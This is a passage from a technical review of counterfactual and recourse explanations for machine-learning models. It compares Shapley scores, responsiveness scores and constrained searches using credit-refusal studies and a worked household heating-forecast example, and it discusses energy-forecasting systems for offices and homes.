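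A zero score can mislead just as easily. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that found Shapley values near zero for certain eligibility criteria and concluded that these criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The setpoint in the heating example shows why this conclusion doesn't follow.

Residents know more than the reader assumed in the theorem. Most people know that a lower setpoint saves heat in winter, but they are less likely to know how much. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again to find out. For a load forecast, this means calculating f(x + a) for each change a that the household is considering.

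### Responsiveness scores

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turned this approach into an alternative to attribution for people whom a lender has refused. The responsiveness score of an input is the share of permitted changes to that input alone that would lead to approval:

μ(j) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval, for a drawn at random from the permitted changes to input j )

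In their illustration, the model refuses an applicant aged 24 who has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant could reduce the number of loans to two, one or none, and the model would approve two of these three cases, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that input scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

To calculate the score, the software first builds a *reachable set*, which contains every combination of inputs the person could reach by changing one input, including any side effects on other inputs. If the inputs have only a few possible values, the software lists the whole set. Otherwise, it draws a sample. It then runs the model on each combination and counts the approvals. The set does not depend on the model, so a lender can use the same one to compare several models before choosing one.

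Cheon and colleagues used three collections of loan records. HELOC covers 5,842 applicants for credit secured on their homes, German Credit 1,000 applicants, and GiveMeSomeCredit 120,268 borrowers. They converted the inputs into categories and trained three types of model on each collection. They then listed, for every refused applicant, the four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, since the US regulator recommends giving four reasons. They also tried the simplest repair, deleting the fixed inputs and listing the four highest scores among the rest.

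The table shows how many of these lists contained no responsive input, meaning no input that could lead to approval on its own. The figures are for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Some applicants had no responsive input at all, so the second column gives the lowest share that any method could have achieved.

| Data | No responsive input exists | SHAP | SHAP, fixed inputs deleted | LIME | LIME, fixed inputs deleted |
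|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 59.0% | 77.3% | 70.3% | 92.7% | 76.8% |
| German Credit | 25.8% | 100% | 65.1% | 91.7% | 59.4% |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 27.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

The figure of 77.3% for SHAP on HELOC overstates its failures, because most of these applicants had no responsive input to find. Among the 41.0% who did, SHAP's lists included at least one for a little over half, and LIME's for fewer than one in five. On German Credit, SHAP's lists included no responsive inputs, although nearly three quarters of refused applicants had one. For the other two types of model, the share of SHAP's lists without a responsive input ranged from 26.8% for a random forest on GiveMeSomeCredit to 99.1% on German Credit for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

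Deleting the fixed inputs lowered SHAP's share by only seven points on HELOC. There, 31 of the 43 inputs counted as changeable, so the main difficulty was choosing among them. Deleting the fixed inputs helped much more on German Credit, where only nine of 36 inputs were changeable. In the heating example, deleting the weather would leave 4.375 kWh attributed to the hours and none to the setpoint, so the household would still not learn that a lower setpoint helps.

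Even a list with one useful entry can mislead people. After the deletion, only 0.2% of the SHAP lists for HELOC consisted entirely of responsive inputs. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP because each list had to contain four inputs, while applicants with any responsive inputs had only 2.3 of them on average.

### People whose result cannot change

Some applicants had no route to approval, even by changing several inputs together. In the HELOC data, this was true of 22.2% of those refused under logistic regression, 31.3% under a random forest and 53.1% under XGBoost. The three models were about equally accurate on new applicants, so a lender could have chosen the one that left the fewest people without a route to approval, with almost no loss of accuracy.

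SHAP still produced a list for these applicants. One list included the average age of the applicant's accounts and their credit card debt relative to the limit, which suggests that changing these would help. Cheon and colleagues propose giving no such explanation and informing the developers or the regulator instead. A further 36.8% of those refused by logistic regression on HELOC could get approval only by changing two or more inputs at once, so they would need a warning that no single change is enough.

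The true number of people without options is probably higher, because the team applied only limits that hold for everyone and treated the average age of accounts as changeable, even though raising it mostly takes waiting. The conversion into categories is another reason for caution. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping a numerical input like this substantially changed the SHAP scores in most cases, but changed the model's decision in at most 5.8% of cases.

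Cheon and colleagues still found further problems in a second test, which used ungrouped numbers from GiveMeSomeCredit. One applicant, who was using 99% of the available credit, would have been approved after reducing this to 66% but not to 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have been approved only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists included even one input that, when changed in the direction people would expect, led to approval at every value beyond some threshold.

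A list of the inputs someone could change to get a different result cannot replace the reasons for a decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that US credit rules require lenders' refusal notices to include every principal reason, partly because the notices are meant to expose discrimination. If age was the reason, the applicant needs to know, even though nobody can change their age.

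Explanations in ordinary language can also fail to show how to change an outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested whether language models that explain a refusal also describe a change that would lead to approval. When there were several reasons for the refusal, the most capable models did so in 92% to 99% of cases, and small open models in 23% to 70%. The success rate fell as the number of independent reasons grew, because addressing one leaves the others in place.

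### From approval to kilowatt-hours

*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) extends the responsiveness score in ways that make it usable for forecasts. The target can be any set of acceptable outputs instead of only approval, several inputs can change together, and side effects can depend on chance. In one test on a British score for allocating liver transplants, the acceptable outputs were all those below the current prediction.

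For a household, the acceptable outputs could be all forecasts at least 10% below the present one. Suppose the household in the example could shorten its heating by one to six whole hours, or lower its setpoint from 21 °C to as little as 18 °C in half-degree steps. Each input then has six possible changes. The table shows the share of these changes that would meet various targets.

| Target | Forecast must be at most | Hours | Setpoint |
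|---|---|---|---|
| Any reduction | just under 49.5 kWh | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5% lower | 47.0 kWh | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 10% lower | 44.6 kWh | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 20% lower | 39.6 kWh | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The scores depend heavily on the target. With the easiest target, the two inputs look equally good. With the hardest, the setpoint looks useless, although changing it could save up to 6.75 kWh. Changing it could also be enough to meet the target when combined with shorter heating. Heating for 15 hours would use 41.25 kWh at 21 °C, which misses the target, but 39.4 kWh at 20 °C, which meets it.

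The scores also depend on which changes count. If the household were as free to raise the setpoint as to lower it, the setpoint's scores would halve, even though the household would have the same opportunities to save. An explanation of a forecast should therefore give the saving from each permitted change as well as the share of changes that reach a target. In the example, each hour less saves 2.75 kWh and each degree less saves 2.25 kWh. The household can then judge whether an hour or a degree is easier to give up. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* accounts for how hard changes are by measuring the effort of the easiest set that leads to approval. It finds that rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the model met the usual standards of fairness.

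Two tools from *Responsiveness Verification* can be applied to forecasts with little alteration. The first determines how many changes to try. If 29 randomly chosen permitted changes all miss the target, fewer than one in ten of all permitted changes would reach it, with 95% confidence. The second identifies which limit prevents the target from being reached. In data on former prisoners in New York State, 17.3% of those whom a model predicted would be rearrested would have received the same prediction even with a cleared criminal record. Lifting the limits one at a time showed that age at release and a record of drug abuse were mainly responsible. An energy tool could test a tenant's limits in the same way. If the tenant could reach the target only when the tool allowed insulation, the tenant would need to approach the landlord.

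Many household models have only fixed inputs, so all their responsiveness scores for tomorrow's load are zero, even when the household could save several kilowatt-hours by turning down the thermostat.

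## Searching only among the changes a person can make

When a household model includes controllable inputs, a program can search for changes that bring the forecast down to a chosen level. In the earlier example of the heated house, 18 hours of heating at 21 °C use 49.5 kWh when it is −1 °C outside. Suppose the household wants to use no more than 42 kWh. Several changes would lower the forecast enough, including warmer weather, so the search needs rules about which changes to consider.

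### The original search

Wachter and colleagues look for new inputs x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the present inputs, f for the model and y′ for the desired output (42 kWh). The first term measures how far the new forecast is from the target, and the second measures how far the new inputs are from the present ones. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising the weight λ each time, until the forecast is close enough to the target. A single search can get stuck, so the program also starts from several random points. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

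One suggested distance d adds up the sizes of the changes to all inputs, after dividing each by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the input varies in the data. The division makes degrees and hours comparable, and makes a change count for less if the input varies a lot. This distance also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs.

For a household forecast, that last property is a drawback. Outdoor temperature varies widely over a winter, while many people rarely adjust their thermostat. Suppose the median absolute deviations are 4 °C for outdoor temperature, 1.5 hours for heating time and 0.5 °C for the setpoint. The table shows four ways to reach 42 kWh.

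| What changes | New value | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 2.3 °C instead of −1 °C | 0.8 |
| Hours of heating | 15.3 instead of 18 | 1.8 |
| Setpoint and hours | 20 °C and 16 hours | 3.3 |
| Setpoint | 17.7 °C instead of 21 °C | 6.7 |

A free search would return the first row: "If it were 3.3 °C warmer outside, the forecast would be 42 kWh."

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. At first, the search assigned impossible values to race, such as −0.3, so they ran it once for each permitted value and kept the result closer to the student's actual data. For the two black students among their five examples, the explanation then included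 being white as well as having a higher exam score. This is useful evidence that the model may discriminate, but the students can't follow it as advice because they can't change their race.

Offering several different counterfactuals, as they proposed, would probably show the household at least one change it could make, but the household would have to work out for itself which changes were possible.

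### Adding the action set

Ustun and colleagues built the limits into the search itself:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The change a must come from the action set A(x), which leaves fixed inputs as they are. For the house, the condition "f(x + a) = approval" becomes "f(x + a) is at most 42 kWh". The search can no longer return a warmer day, however close it is to the original input. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, a 2026 paper, likewise counts a recommendation as feasible only if fixed inputs keep their values, one-way inputs move in the permitted direction, and the new inputs are consistent with known causal links.

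Suppose the household won't accept less than 19 °C indoors. Lowering the setpoint alone is no longer enough, because at 19 °C the forecast is still 45 kWh. The other two changes, heating for 15.3 hours at 21 °C or for 16 hours at 20 °C, still work.

Ustun and colleagues give each controllable input a list of permitted new values, each with a penalty. A solver then picks at most one new value per input. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the combination with the lowest penalty that reached the target, or to prove that no combination did. The method requires a linear model, but the heating formula is not linear because it multiplies hours by a temperature difference.

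With so few controllable inputs, however, a program can try every combination. Setpoints from 19 °C to 21 °C in half-degree steps and heating times from 12 to 18 whole hours give 35 combinations, of which 23 meet the target. Most of these are less comfortable than necessary. For only two of them, adding back either half a degree or an hour would miss the target: 15 hours at 21 °C, which uses 41.25 kWh, and 16 hours at 20 °C, which uses exactly 42 kWh.

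It makes sense to show the household both. With the distance measure described above, a search that returns one answer would always change a single input in this example, even if the household would find small changes to two inputs easier. Ustun and colleagues produce a list by solving the problem, excluding the combination of inputs just used, and solving it again. In one of their examples, a person refused credit could raise their most recent payment from nothing to $790, or raise it to $515 and have one more month with a zero balance.

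They also warn that such a list can fail if the person unknowingly changes something that isn't on it. A household that cuts its heating to 15 hours and then turns the thermostat up to 22 °C to compensate would use 43.1 kWh. The explanation should therefore state which other settings must stay the same.

Several recent systems for buildings search in similar ways. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replays a year of operation in ten-minute steps. At each step it tries a grid of slightly different coolant temperatures and flow rates, capping the temperature and holding the computers' power use, the calendar and past readings fixed. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) explains why a device in a smart home or office is not in the state the user expected. In one example, sunny weather, an earlier time of day or an empty room would each have produced the expected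 state. The method recommends emptying the room, because nobody can change the weather or the time.

Users can also propose the changes themselves. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), a conversational tool for energy consumption models, lets a specialist ask what would move a prediction from high consumption to low, and searches for a small change that would do it. The specialist can also ask what would happen if the indoor temperature were five degrees higher. A resident who asks about a particular change will probably choose one they can make, but may not think of the best one.

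### Targets for a whole series

The house example has one forecast for one day, but many load forecasts consist of a series of hourly values. Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, introduced a method called ForecastCF for such series. The user sets a lower limit α and an upper limit β for every forecast step, and these form a band. A household could ask for an evening peak below 3 kW, for example, while leaving plenty of room at night. The search then reduces this quantity:

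v × ( ‖f(x\*) − α‖ + ‖β − f(x\*)‖ )

The series x\* is the altered input, and the bracket measures how far its forecast is from the two edges of the band. The factor v is 0 for steps inside the band and 1 for steps outside it, so the program works only on the steps still outside it. The program starts from the original series, adjusts it slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats until every step is inside the band or it reaches the maximum number of rounds, which was 100 in the experiments. The formula has no penalty for large changes, so the result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops as soon as it succeeds.

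Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF with four neural networks on six data sets, including cash withdrawals, share prices and blood pressure. Across the 24 combinations of network and data set, between 56% and 100% of the forecast steps fell inside the band. ForecastCF did better in every combination than two simple alternatives, scaling the whole input series and copying a suitable series from the training data.

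ForecastCF alters the past values of the series being forecast. For a household, an explanation might be that tomorrow's peak would be lower if last Tuesday's consumption had been lower. The household cannot change that, and even for a forecast further ahead it would still have to work out how to use less. Wang and colleagues' main example is shop sales, which they suggest changing through prices and advertising, but neither is an input to the model. They left such outside variables to future work.

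The results also depend heavily on how the user sets the band. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the input series, for instance by starting at the median of recent values. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, object that this makes the target easier to reach and hides how difficult the desired outcome is. They set targets independently of the individual series. With these targets, ForecastCF brought only 32% to 62% of steps in the cash withdrawal data inside the band, compared with at least 99% in the original tests. The forecasting models were different too, so the targets may not explain the whole drop. A household could sensibly use a target based on its own data, such as 10% less than its forecast, or an independent one, such as the limit on the power its connection can supply.

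ConTex trains a neural network once to estimate which past steps to change and by how much, instead of starting a new search for every series. On hourly electricity data, ConTex brought 94% to 96% of forecast steps inside the band, compared with 62% to 76% for ForecastCF. In a speed test on the cash data, ConTex took about 0.007 seconds per series, while ForecastCF took between half a minute and nearly two minutes.

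Like ForecastCF, ConTex changes past values of the series being forecast. Even with the forecasting model that needed the fewest changes, it altered an average of about 68 of the preceding 288 hours of electricity data. It also has no explicit rule to keep the altered series realistic. A faster and more successful search doesn't solve the household's problem if it changes inputs the household can't change.

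### Searching among outside variables

*Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) presents a method called CET-X. Its model predicts a series from its own past and from outside variables, such as a product's sales from earlier sales and advertising. The method searches only among changes to the outside variables. Nobody can control some of these, such as temperature and weather, so Kinjo also shows how to restrict the search to selected variables. For a household, these could be the thermostat setpoint and the hours of heating.

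CET-X looks for new values Z̃ of the selected variables that minimise:

Σ w(t) × (target(t) − forecast(t))² + λ × d(Z̃, Z)

The sum runs over the last few periods. The weight w(t) sets how much it matters to reach the target in period t, and d measures the distance from the original values Z. Here λ weights the changes, so a larger λ leads to smaller changes, the opposite of its effect in Wachter and colleagues' formula.

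CET-X may therefore, by design, recommend a change too small to reach the target. Suppose the program can change only the hours of heating in the example and measures distance by the square of the change. It would recommend 2.4 fewer hours with λ = 1, for a forecast of 42.9 kWh, and 1.6 fewer hours with λ = 5, for a forecast of 45.0 kWh. Both forecasts exceed the limit of 42 kWh, so a household with a strict limit needs to make it a condition that any recommendation must meet, as in Ustun and colleagues' version.

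The program calculates the forecasts in order and uses each one as an input to the next. If a lower setpoint reduces Monday's consumption, the forecast for Tuesday uses that lower figure. This is the right way to handle an input such as past consumption, which a person can change only indirectly.

Kinjo first tested CET-X on simulated data with two outside variables, whose true effects were 0.2 and 0.5. This case has an exact solution, and CET-X came close to it. The average recommended changes for the latest period were 0.72 and 1.72, roughly in proportion to the true effects. In a second simulation with a non-linear model, the average changes were close to zero because the best direction varied from one period to the next. Always raising an input would have been a poor rule there, even though the input mattered.

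The test on real data used 61 months of Google searches in Japan. The target series was searches for sake, and the outside variables were searches for Japanese cuisine and for hot pot. Kinjo looked for recommended changes with both variables free to change and with only one free at a time. When only cuisine could change, the recommended values rose steadily from the beginning. When only hot pot could change, most of the increase came in the latest period. The recommended increase in hot pot at the end was smaller when both could change than when only hot pot could.

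Kinjo interprets this as a sign that promoting Japanese cuisine would raise sake sales in the long term, and that promoting hot pot would raise them in the short term. That goes well beyond the data, which include neither sales nor promotions. Searches for sake and for hot pot follow a similar seasonal pattern, so both may rise because it is winter. None of the experiments included weather or any other variable that was held fixed because nobody can control it. The experiments show that the restricted search works as a calculation, but they don't show that its advice would work for a household.

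CET-X was also designed to explain the past. It can show which heating settings would have kept last week's consumption at a certain level, because the actual settings are on record. For next week, there are no recorded settings from which to measure a change. Kinjo suggests using the latest value, an average of recent values or a forecast of the outside variables. The choice affects the size of the recommended change. If the thermostat is at 21 °C today but averaged 20 °C over the past month, a recommended setpoint of 20 °C is one degree below the latest value and the same as the average. A programmed thermostat schedule would be a better starting point, since it records what the household plans to do. The coming week's weather would have to come from a forecast.

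### Freezing inputs or deleting changes afterwards

Deleting impossible changes from the answers of a free search can leave advice that misses the target. Suppose the target is 42 kWh, and a free search finds that the house would reach it with 16.8 hours of heating on a day two degrees warmer. Deleting the weather change leaves advice to heat for 16.8 hours, which uses 46.2 kWh on the actual day. A search that held the weather fixed from the start would have returned 15.3 hours.

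Freezing an input is usually simple. If the program tries a list of combinations, the developer leaves out those that change the input. If the program adjusts inputs step by step, the developer blocks adjustments to the frozen input. The iCARMA method of Budde and colleagues assigns each person a list of ones and zeros, and the network may recommend changes only to the inputs marked with a one.

*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (Luzio, 2026) measured how much the timing matters for models that add up the results of many decision trees. For a refused applicant, Luzio's method, COACH, finds an accepted one and recommends changes that would make the two more alike. An early example advised someone to raise the average age of their accounts from 38 to 74 months, which would have required opening them three years earlier.

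Luzio then labelled each input as changeable, changeable in only one direction, or fixed. Wherever a recommended change was impossible, Luzio restored the original value, then ran the model again. The test included three existing methods, NICE, FACE and Feature Tweaking. For COACH, Luzio also tried a version that uses the labels to choose the accepted applicant. The table shows the share of recommendations that still led to the desired result in two credit datasets and one income dataset.

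| Method | HELOC | Taiwan credit | Adult income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COACH, all changes allowed | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| COACH, labels used in the search | 64.8% | 31.5% | 75.2% | 57.2% |
| COACH, changes deleted afterwards | 54.7% | 8.7% | 70.8% | 44.7% |
| FACE, changes deleted afterwards | 34.3% | 18.7% | 76.7% | 43.2% |
| NICE, changes deleted afterwards | 37.2% | 11.5% | 74.0% | 40.9% |
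| Feature Tweaking, changes deleted afterwards | 20.8% | 9.0% | 89.3% | 39.7% |

Using the labels in the search raised COACH's average from 44.7% to 57.2% and improved results on all three data sets. The gain was largest on the Taiwanese data, where fewer than one in ten recommendations worked after deletion.

According to Luzio, deleting impossible changes does the most harm to recommendations that change only a few inputs, because little remains. NICE, which changes few inputs, fell from 99.3% to 40.9% on average. This is a reason not to judge a free search by how short its answers are. In the house example, the shortest and closest answer was the warmer day, and deleting the weather from it leaves no advice.

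The averages make the evidence for broader recommendations look stronger than it is. When changes were deleted afterwards, COACH beat the other methods on HELOC but did worse than all of them on the other two data sets. On the income data, Feature Tweaking with deletion beat even the version of COACH that used the labels.

The comparison between the two versions of COACH is more convincing because little else differs, but it covers only one method and three data sets. The better version favors accepted applicants who differ from the refused one mainly in changeable inputs, without holding the fixed inputs completely constant, so it still has to delete impossible changes afterwards. Luzio considers 57% too low for practical use and recommends searching directly for applicants whose position the refused person could reach.

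### When no permitted change is enough

When a search limited to possible changes finds nothing, the system has to determine whether no permitted change reaches the target or the program has failed to find one. Ustun and colleagues point out that a failed search does not in itself prove that no solution exists. For linear models, their solver can prove that there is none. ForecastCF and CET-X cannot, because they follow a path through the possible values without checking all of them.

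Kothari and colleagues propose a procedure in which a program first checks some of the combinations the person could reach. If one of them works, the person has an option. If none does, the program flags the case as a possible dead end, then builds and checks the complete set, which takes longer.

Suppose the household in the example needs at least 17 hours of heating and a temperature of at least 19 °C. In this formula, reducing either setting always lowers consumption, so the program only has to check the lowest permitted value of both. That gives 42.5 kWh, so the household cannot get down to 42 kWh. With a trained model, the program would have to check every combination, because the forecast may not always fall when a setting is reduced.

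The system should not offer the warmer day as advice. The household can still get most of what it wanted, so the system could report, "Within your limits, the lowest possible forecast is 42.5 kWh, with 17 hours of heating at 19 °C. If you accepted 18.5 °C, it would be 41.4 kWh." If the system has not checked every combination, it should report only that it found no change that reaches the target, and give the best one it found.

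## Putting a controllable input into an energy forecast

A search limited to controllable inputs works only if the model has at least one such input. Most household energy forecasting models have none, but researchers in Crete added one to a model of an office building.

### The office building in Crete

*Explainable Approaches for Forecasting Building Electricity Consumption*, by Sakkas, Yfanti and colleagues, is about a university office building of roughly 1,300 square metres. After interviewing four experts, the team prioritised indoor conditions, which users can act on.

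For a year, a meter reported the building's electricity use every four minutes, and three sensors measured indoor temperature and humidity. To save battery power, the sensors reported only when the temperature had changed by half a degree or the humidity by 2%, so their reports typically came between half an hour and five hours apart. The team averaged the temperature over the three locations and combined it with weather, past consumption, the hour and the day of the week in dozens of models.

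Indoor temperature was the only input the building's users could influence, and only indirectly, since the models had no input for the setpoint itself.

The main method was genetic programming, which starts from random formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful ones. In winter and spring, its best models had errors 18% to 39% lower than those of the best neural networks and statistical models. The team had also hoped that people could read the formulas, but they were far too complicated, so the team used SHAP to find out which inputs drove the forecasts.

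### A misleading sign

For the summer, the team first replaced the indoor and outdoor temperatures with the absolute difference between them, reasoning that this gap drives the need for cooling. The SHAP scores made little sense, as one version of the model showed no clear trend and another, trained on less data, gave lower forecasts when the gap was larger.

Sakkas and colleagues traced the problem to the early afternoon, when people left work. Consumption fell, but the gap kept growing because the building responds slowly to changes in heat. The model therefore learned to associate a large gap with low consumption. In summer, more cooling widens the gap, so a counterfactual from such a model could have recommended more air conditioning as a way to save electricity. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The best genetic programming models for winter and spring used the same variable.

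The team then tried three other sets of inputs. All the summer models in the table also use past consumption.

| Other inputs | What SHAP showed about indoor temperature |
|---|---|
| Indoor–outdoor gap, holiday | Visible only through the gap, with an unclear or reversed effect |
| Indoor temperature, outdoor temperature, holiday | Most important input; cooler rooms raise the forecast |
| Indoor temperature, outdoor temperature, work hour | Much less important; no clear direction |
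| Indoor temperature, outdoor temperature (work hours only) | Third of three inputs; cooler rooms raise the forecast |

The yes-or-no input "work hour" replaced "holiday" and became the most important input. A likely reason is that lights, computers and cooling all run while people are at work. Without this input, the model could have used a cool room as a sign that the office was open, making indoor temperature look more important than it was. Something similar could happen in a home if the heating runs mainly when people are in.

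The team responded by building separate models for work hours, for other hours on working days, and for holidays. It did this partly to increase the importance of indoor temperature, although a counterfactual needs only a forecast that responds correctly when the input changes. The team had revised the inputs until the direction of the effect matched intuition, so that match is weak evidence that the final summer model was right. The autumn results are more convincing because the team reused the same sets of inputs, and this time warmer rooms raised the forecast, as they should when a building needs heating.

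### The predicted savings

Sakkas and colleagues calculated counterfactuals only for work hours, when somebody is there to act on them, and only when the indoor temperature met two conditions. In summer, it had to be below 25 °C and more than two degrees below the outdoor temperature. The first condition was meant to identify excessive cooling, and the second excluded rooms that were cool only because the weather was cool. In winter, the indoor temperature had to be above 21 °C and more than two degrees above the outdoor temperature.

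In the selected summer hours, making the rooms an average of 2.15 °C warmer lowered the forecast by an average of 6.44%, or about 1.1 kWh per hour. In winter, making them 2.3 °C cooler lowered the forecast by 3.4%, or about 0.4 kWh per hour. The study also gives approximate savings for each degree of change.

| Change in indoor temperature | Summer, warmer rooms | Winter, cooler rooms |
|---|---|---|
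| 1 °C | 3.36% | 1.52% |
| 2 °C | 5.52% | 2.98% |
| 3 °C | 9.65% | 4.50% |

The controller the team had in mind would run these calculations whenever an hour met the conditions. It would then tell people with access to the thermostat how much a change of one, two or three degrees would save. Such a message would come close to an actionable explanation.

The numbers are uncertain. The summer average rests on only 12 cases, each a single hour, and some may come from the same day. The number of cases also differs between the study's tables. The results table has 12 for summer and 100 for winter, while the table showing how many hours met the conditions has 11 and 67.

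The conditions also determine how much the savings matter. With a summer limit of 24 °C instead of 25 °C, only two hours qualified, and with 23 °C none did. The 6.44% saving applies only to those few hours, so the effect on the summer's total consumption would be much smaller. The team points out that the limits reflect a view of what is comfortable, and that the building's users should have a say in them.

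The work-hours model had an average error of 30%, several times larger than the savings it predicted. The predicted savings could still be right, because each compares two forecasts from the same model, which may be off by a similar amount. But a saving of 3% would be hard to confirm by comparing such a forecast with the meter reading. Nobody changed the thermostat to test the predicted savings, and they could be wrong even if the forecasts were accurate.

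The percentages don't transfer to homes either. An office has regular hours, and its staff seldom pay the electricity bill. A home may be occupied at any time and have a different heating system, and in a colder climate, a much larger share of its consumption may depend on the thermostat. But a forecast for homes can follow the same procedure of including something people can influence, checking the direction of its effect, and calculating savings only where a change would be reasonable.

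Sakkas and colleagues suggest extending it to blinds, lights and ventilation, perhaps in forecasts for smaller parts of a building. *Explainability Assistant*, the conversational tool described earlier, comes partly from the same team and uses data from this office. Its model has three inputs, and indoor temperature is again the only one users can influence.

### What residents could change in household systems

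Several home systems are meant to help residents use less electricity or use it at better times. The table shows which of their inputs a resident could change.

| System | What it estimates | Main inputs | What a resident could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shajalal, Boden and Stevens (2024), in *ForecastExplainer* | Consumption over the next hour, day or week | Past use by appliance or part of the home, calendar | Nothing for the present forecast; appliance use that will count in later ones |
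| Béraud and colleagues | Yearly consumption | Floor area, occupants, type of heating and water heating, tariff type | Tariff type; heating, for an owner |
| Farrag, Feldman and colleagues, in *Data and Knowledge–Driven Approach for Energy Profiling in Smart Context-Aware Buildings* | Which group of similar households a home belongs to | Daily consumption, weather | Future consumption, indirectly |
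| Basri, Aditya and Zulherry (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Energy Consumption Optimization in Smart Home Systems* | Consumption in the next hour | Electric current, recent consumption, calendar | Nothing for the present forecast; future consumption, indirectly |

None of the four has an input for the setpoint, for planned appliance use or for when people will be at home.

*ForecastExplainer* comes closest, because it names appliances. Shajalal and colleagues trained neural networks on data from one French and four British homes, then approximated Shapley values to show which appliances and dates contributed to a forecast. In one British home, the fridge and the toaster contributed most. The resident can't switch the fridge off, and a toaster uses little electricity over a week. The toaster may have scored highly because its use shows that people are at home and cooking.

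The inputs are also readings from the past. The model has no input for when the resident plans to run the washing machine next week, so it can't calculate the effect of a different plan.

To evaluate the explanations, Shajalal and colleagues compared the ranking of appliances by Shapley value with their ranking by share of actual consumption. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. This is a reasonable check on whether the explanation reflects where the electricity goes. But an explanation can score well by ranking a large, unavoidable use first, whereas a resident needs to know which uses they could reduce or postpone.

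Béraud and colleagues built a decision tree for papernest using data from 42,000 customers. Its inputs describe the home rather than how it is used, and most change only if the customer renovates or moves. Support staff reported that customers didn't understand why the estimate stayed the same when they adjusted the floor area, so the team made the estimate vary continuously with floor area. This is useful for correcting a wrong entry but not for saving electricity, because hardly anyone can change their floor area. The team also found that it could not predict the consumption of homes using less than 1,000 kWh a year, generally second homes, from the available data. An input for the number of weeks spent there might have helped, and the owner could have changed it.

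Basri and colleagues used data from the same French house as *ForecastExplainer*. The most important input to their model was electric current, with more than three times the SHAP score of the next input. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the voltage in a home is nearly constant, so current is nearly proportional to consumption. Nearly all of current's influence came from the most recent hour, so the explanation amounts to "consumption will be high because it was high an hour ago".

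Their advice is more practical and includes running washing machines and dishwashers and charging electric cars at night instead of during the evening peak between 19:00 and 21:00. However, the start times of these appliances are not inputs to the forecast, and the data, which end in 2010, have no separate reading for a car charger. A plot of average consumption by hour already showed the evening peak, so SHAP was hardly necessary for this advice.

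Basri and colleagues also propose using an input's average SHAP score in peak hours and a feasible reduction in that input to estimate potential savings. This confuses the input's contribution to the forecast with the effect of changing the input. They do warn that SHAP scores are not causal, and they leave a trial in real homes to future work.

The London system built by Farrag and colleagues takes its advice from outside the model. It sorts 4,040 households into six groups by their daily consumption in 2013, then uses SHAP to show how temperature, sunshine and cloud relate to each group's consumption. The language model GPT-4o describes the resulting charts. A second language model combines these descriptions with an energy supplier's guidance, such as the benefits of using power off-peak, and writes recommendations for each group.

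A resident might well be able to follow this guidance, but it would be much the same without the SHAP analysis. All the households shared one set of weather records, so weather can help distinguish the groups only in combination with how much energy each household used. The system's descriptions of who lives in the homes are also guesses. It labels one group as holiday or second homes, partly because of the group's "low overall variation", although the study describes this group as having the second-highest consumption, with a winter peak. Farrag and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendations may seem generalised and would like to add data on household size, working patterns and building characteristics.

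A load-shifting recommender can predict when someone will be at home and which appliances they are likely to use, then suggest the cheapest hour to start each one. The resident can choose the starting hour even if the predictions depend entirely on past use, the calendar and the weather. An explanation of those predictions can help the resident judge whether the suggestion suits their plans, but the action comes from the suggestion, not the explanation. Postponing a wash also reduces its cost more than its electricity use.

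### Newer sources of controllable inputs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) starts with detailed appliance readings from one home rather than a forecast. It selects five appliances with moderate or high potential for saving energy and works out a change in behaviour for each. For the heating and cooling unit, which used 3.61 kW on average, the options include changing the setpoint and running a small device such as a fan alongside the unit, which widens the range of setpoints that people find comfortable. A forecasting model with these options as inputs could compare their effects.

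Thermostat data already exist on a large scale. Through ecobee's Donate Your Data programme, owners of the company's smart thermostats can share their records with researchers. According to *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026), the records include temperature settings, manual overrides, occupancy schedules, indoor temperatures and equipment running times. To convert running time into kilowatt-hours, a forecaster also needs the equipment's power draw. The same paper describes a smaller collection, from a utility's programme, that also includes equipment capacities and the results of home energy assessments.

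*Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency* (2026), which uses settings from 12,257 of these households, cautions that people who buy a smart thermostat and donate their data might respond differently from the general population. The donors' households were slightly larger than the average US household but otherwise similar on the characteristics that researchers could compare.

A forecast can use occupancy information from a written note instead of a sensor. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a test of forecasting systems that draw on background documents, includes a household whose electricity use rises permanently when building work ends and the home becomes fully occupied. The system must account for this change when forecasting the next 180 hours. A resident could supply similar information by typing "we're away this weekend".

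### Sensors, privacy and accuracy

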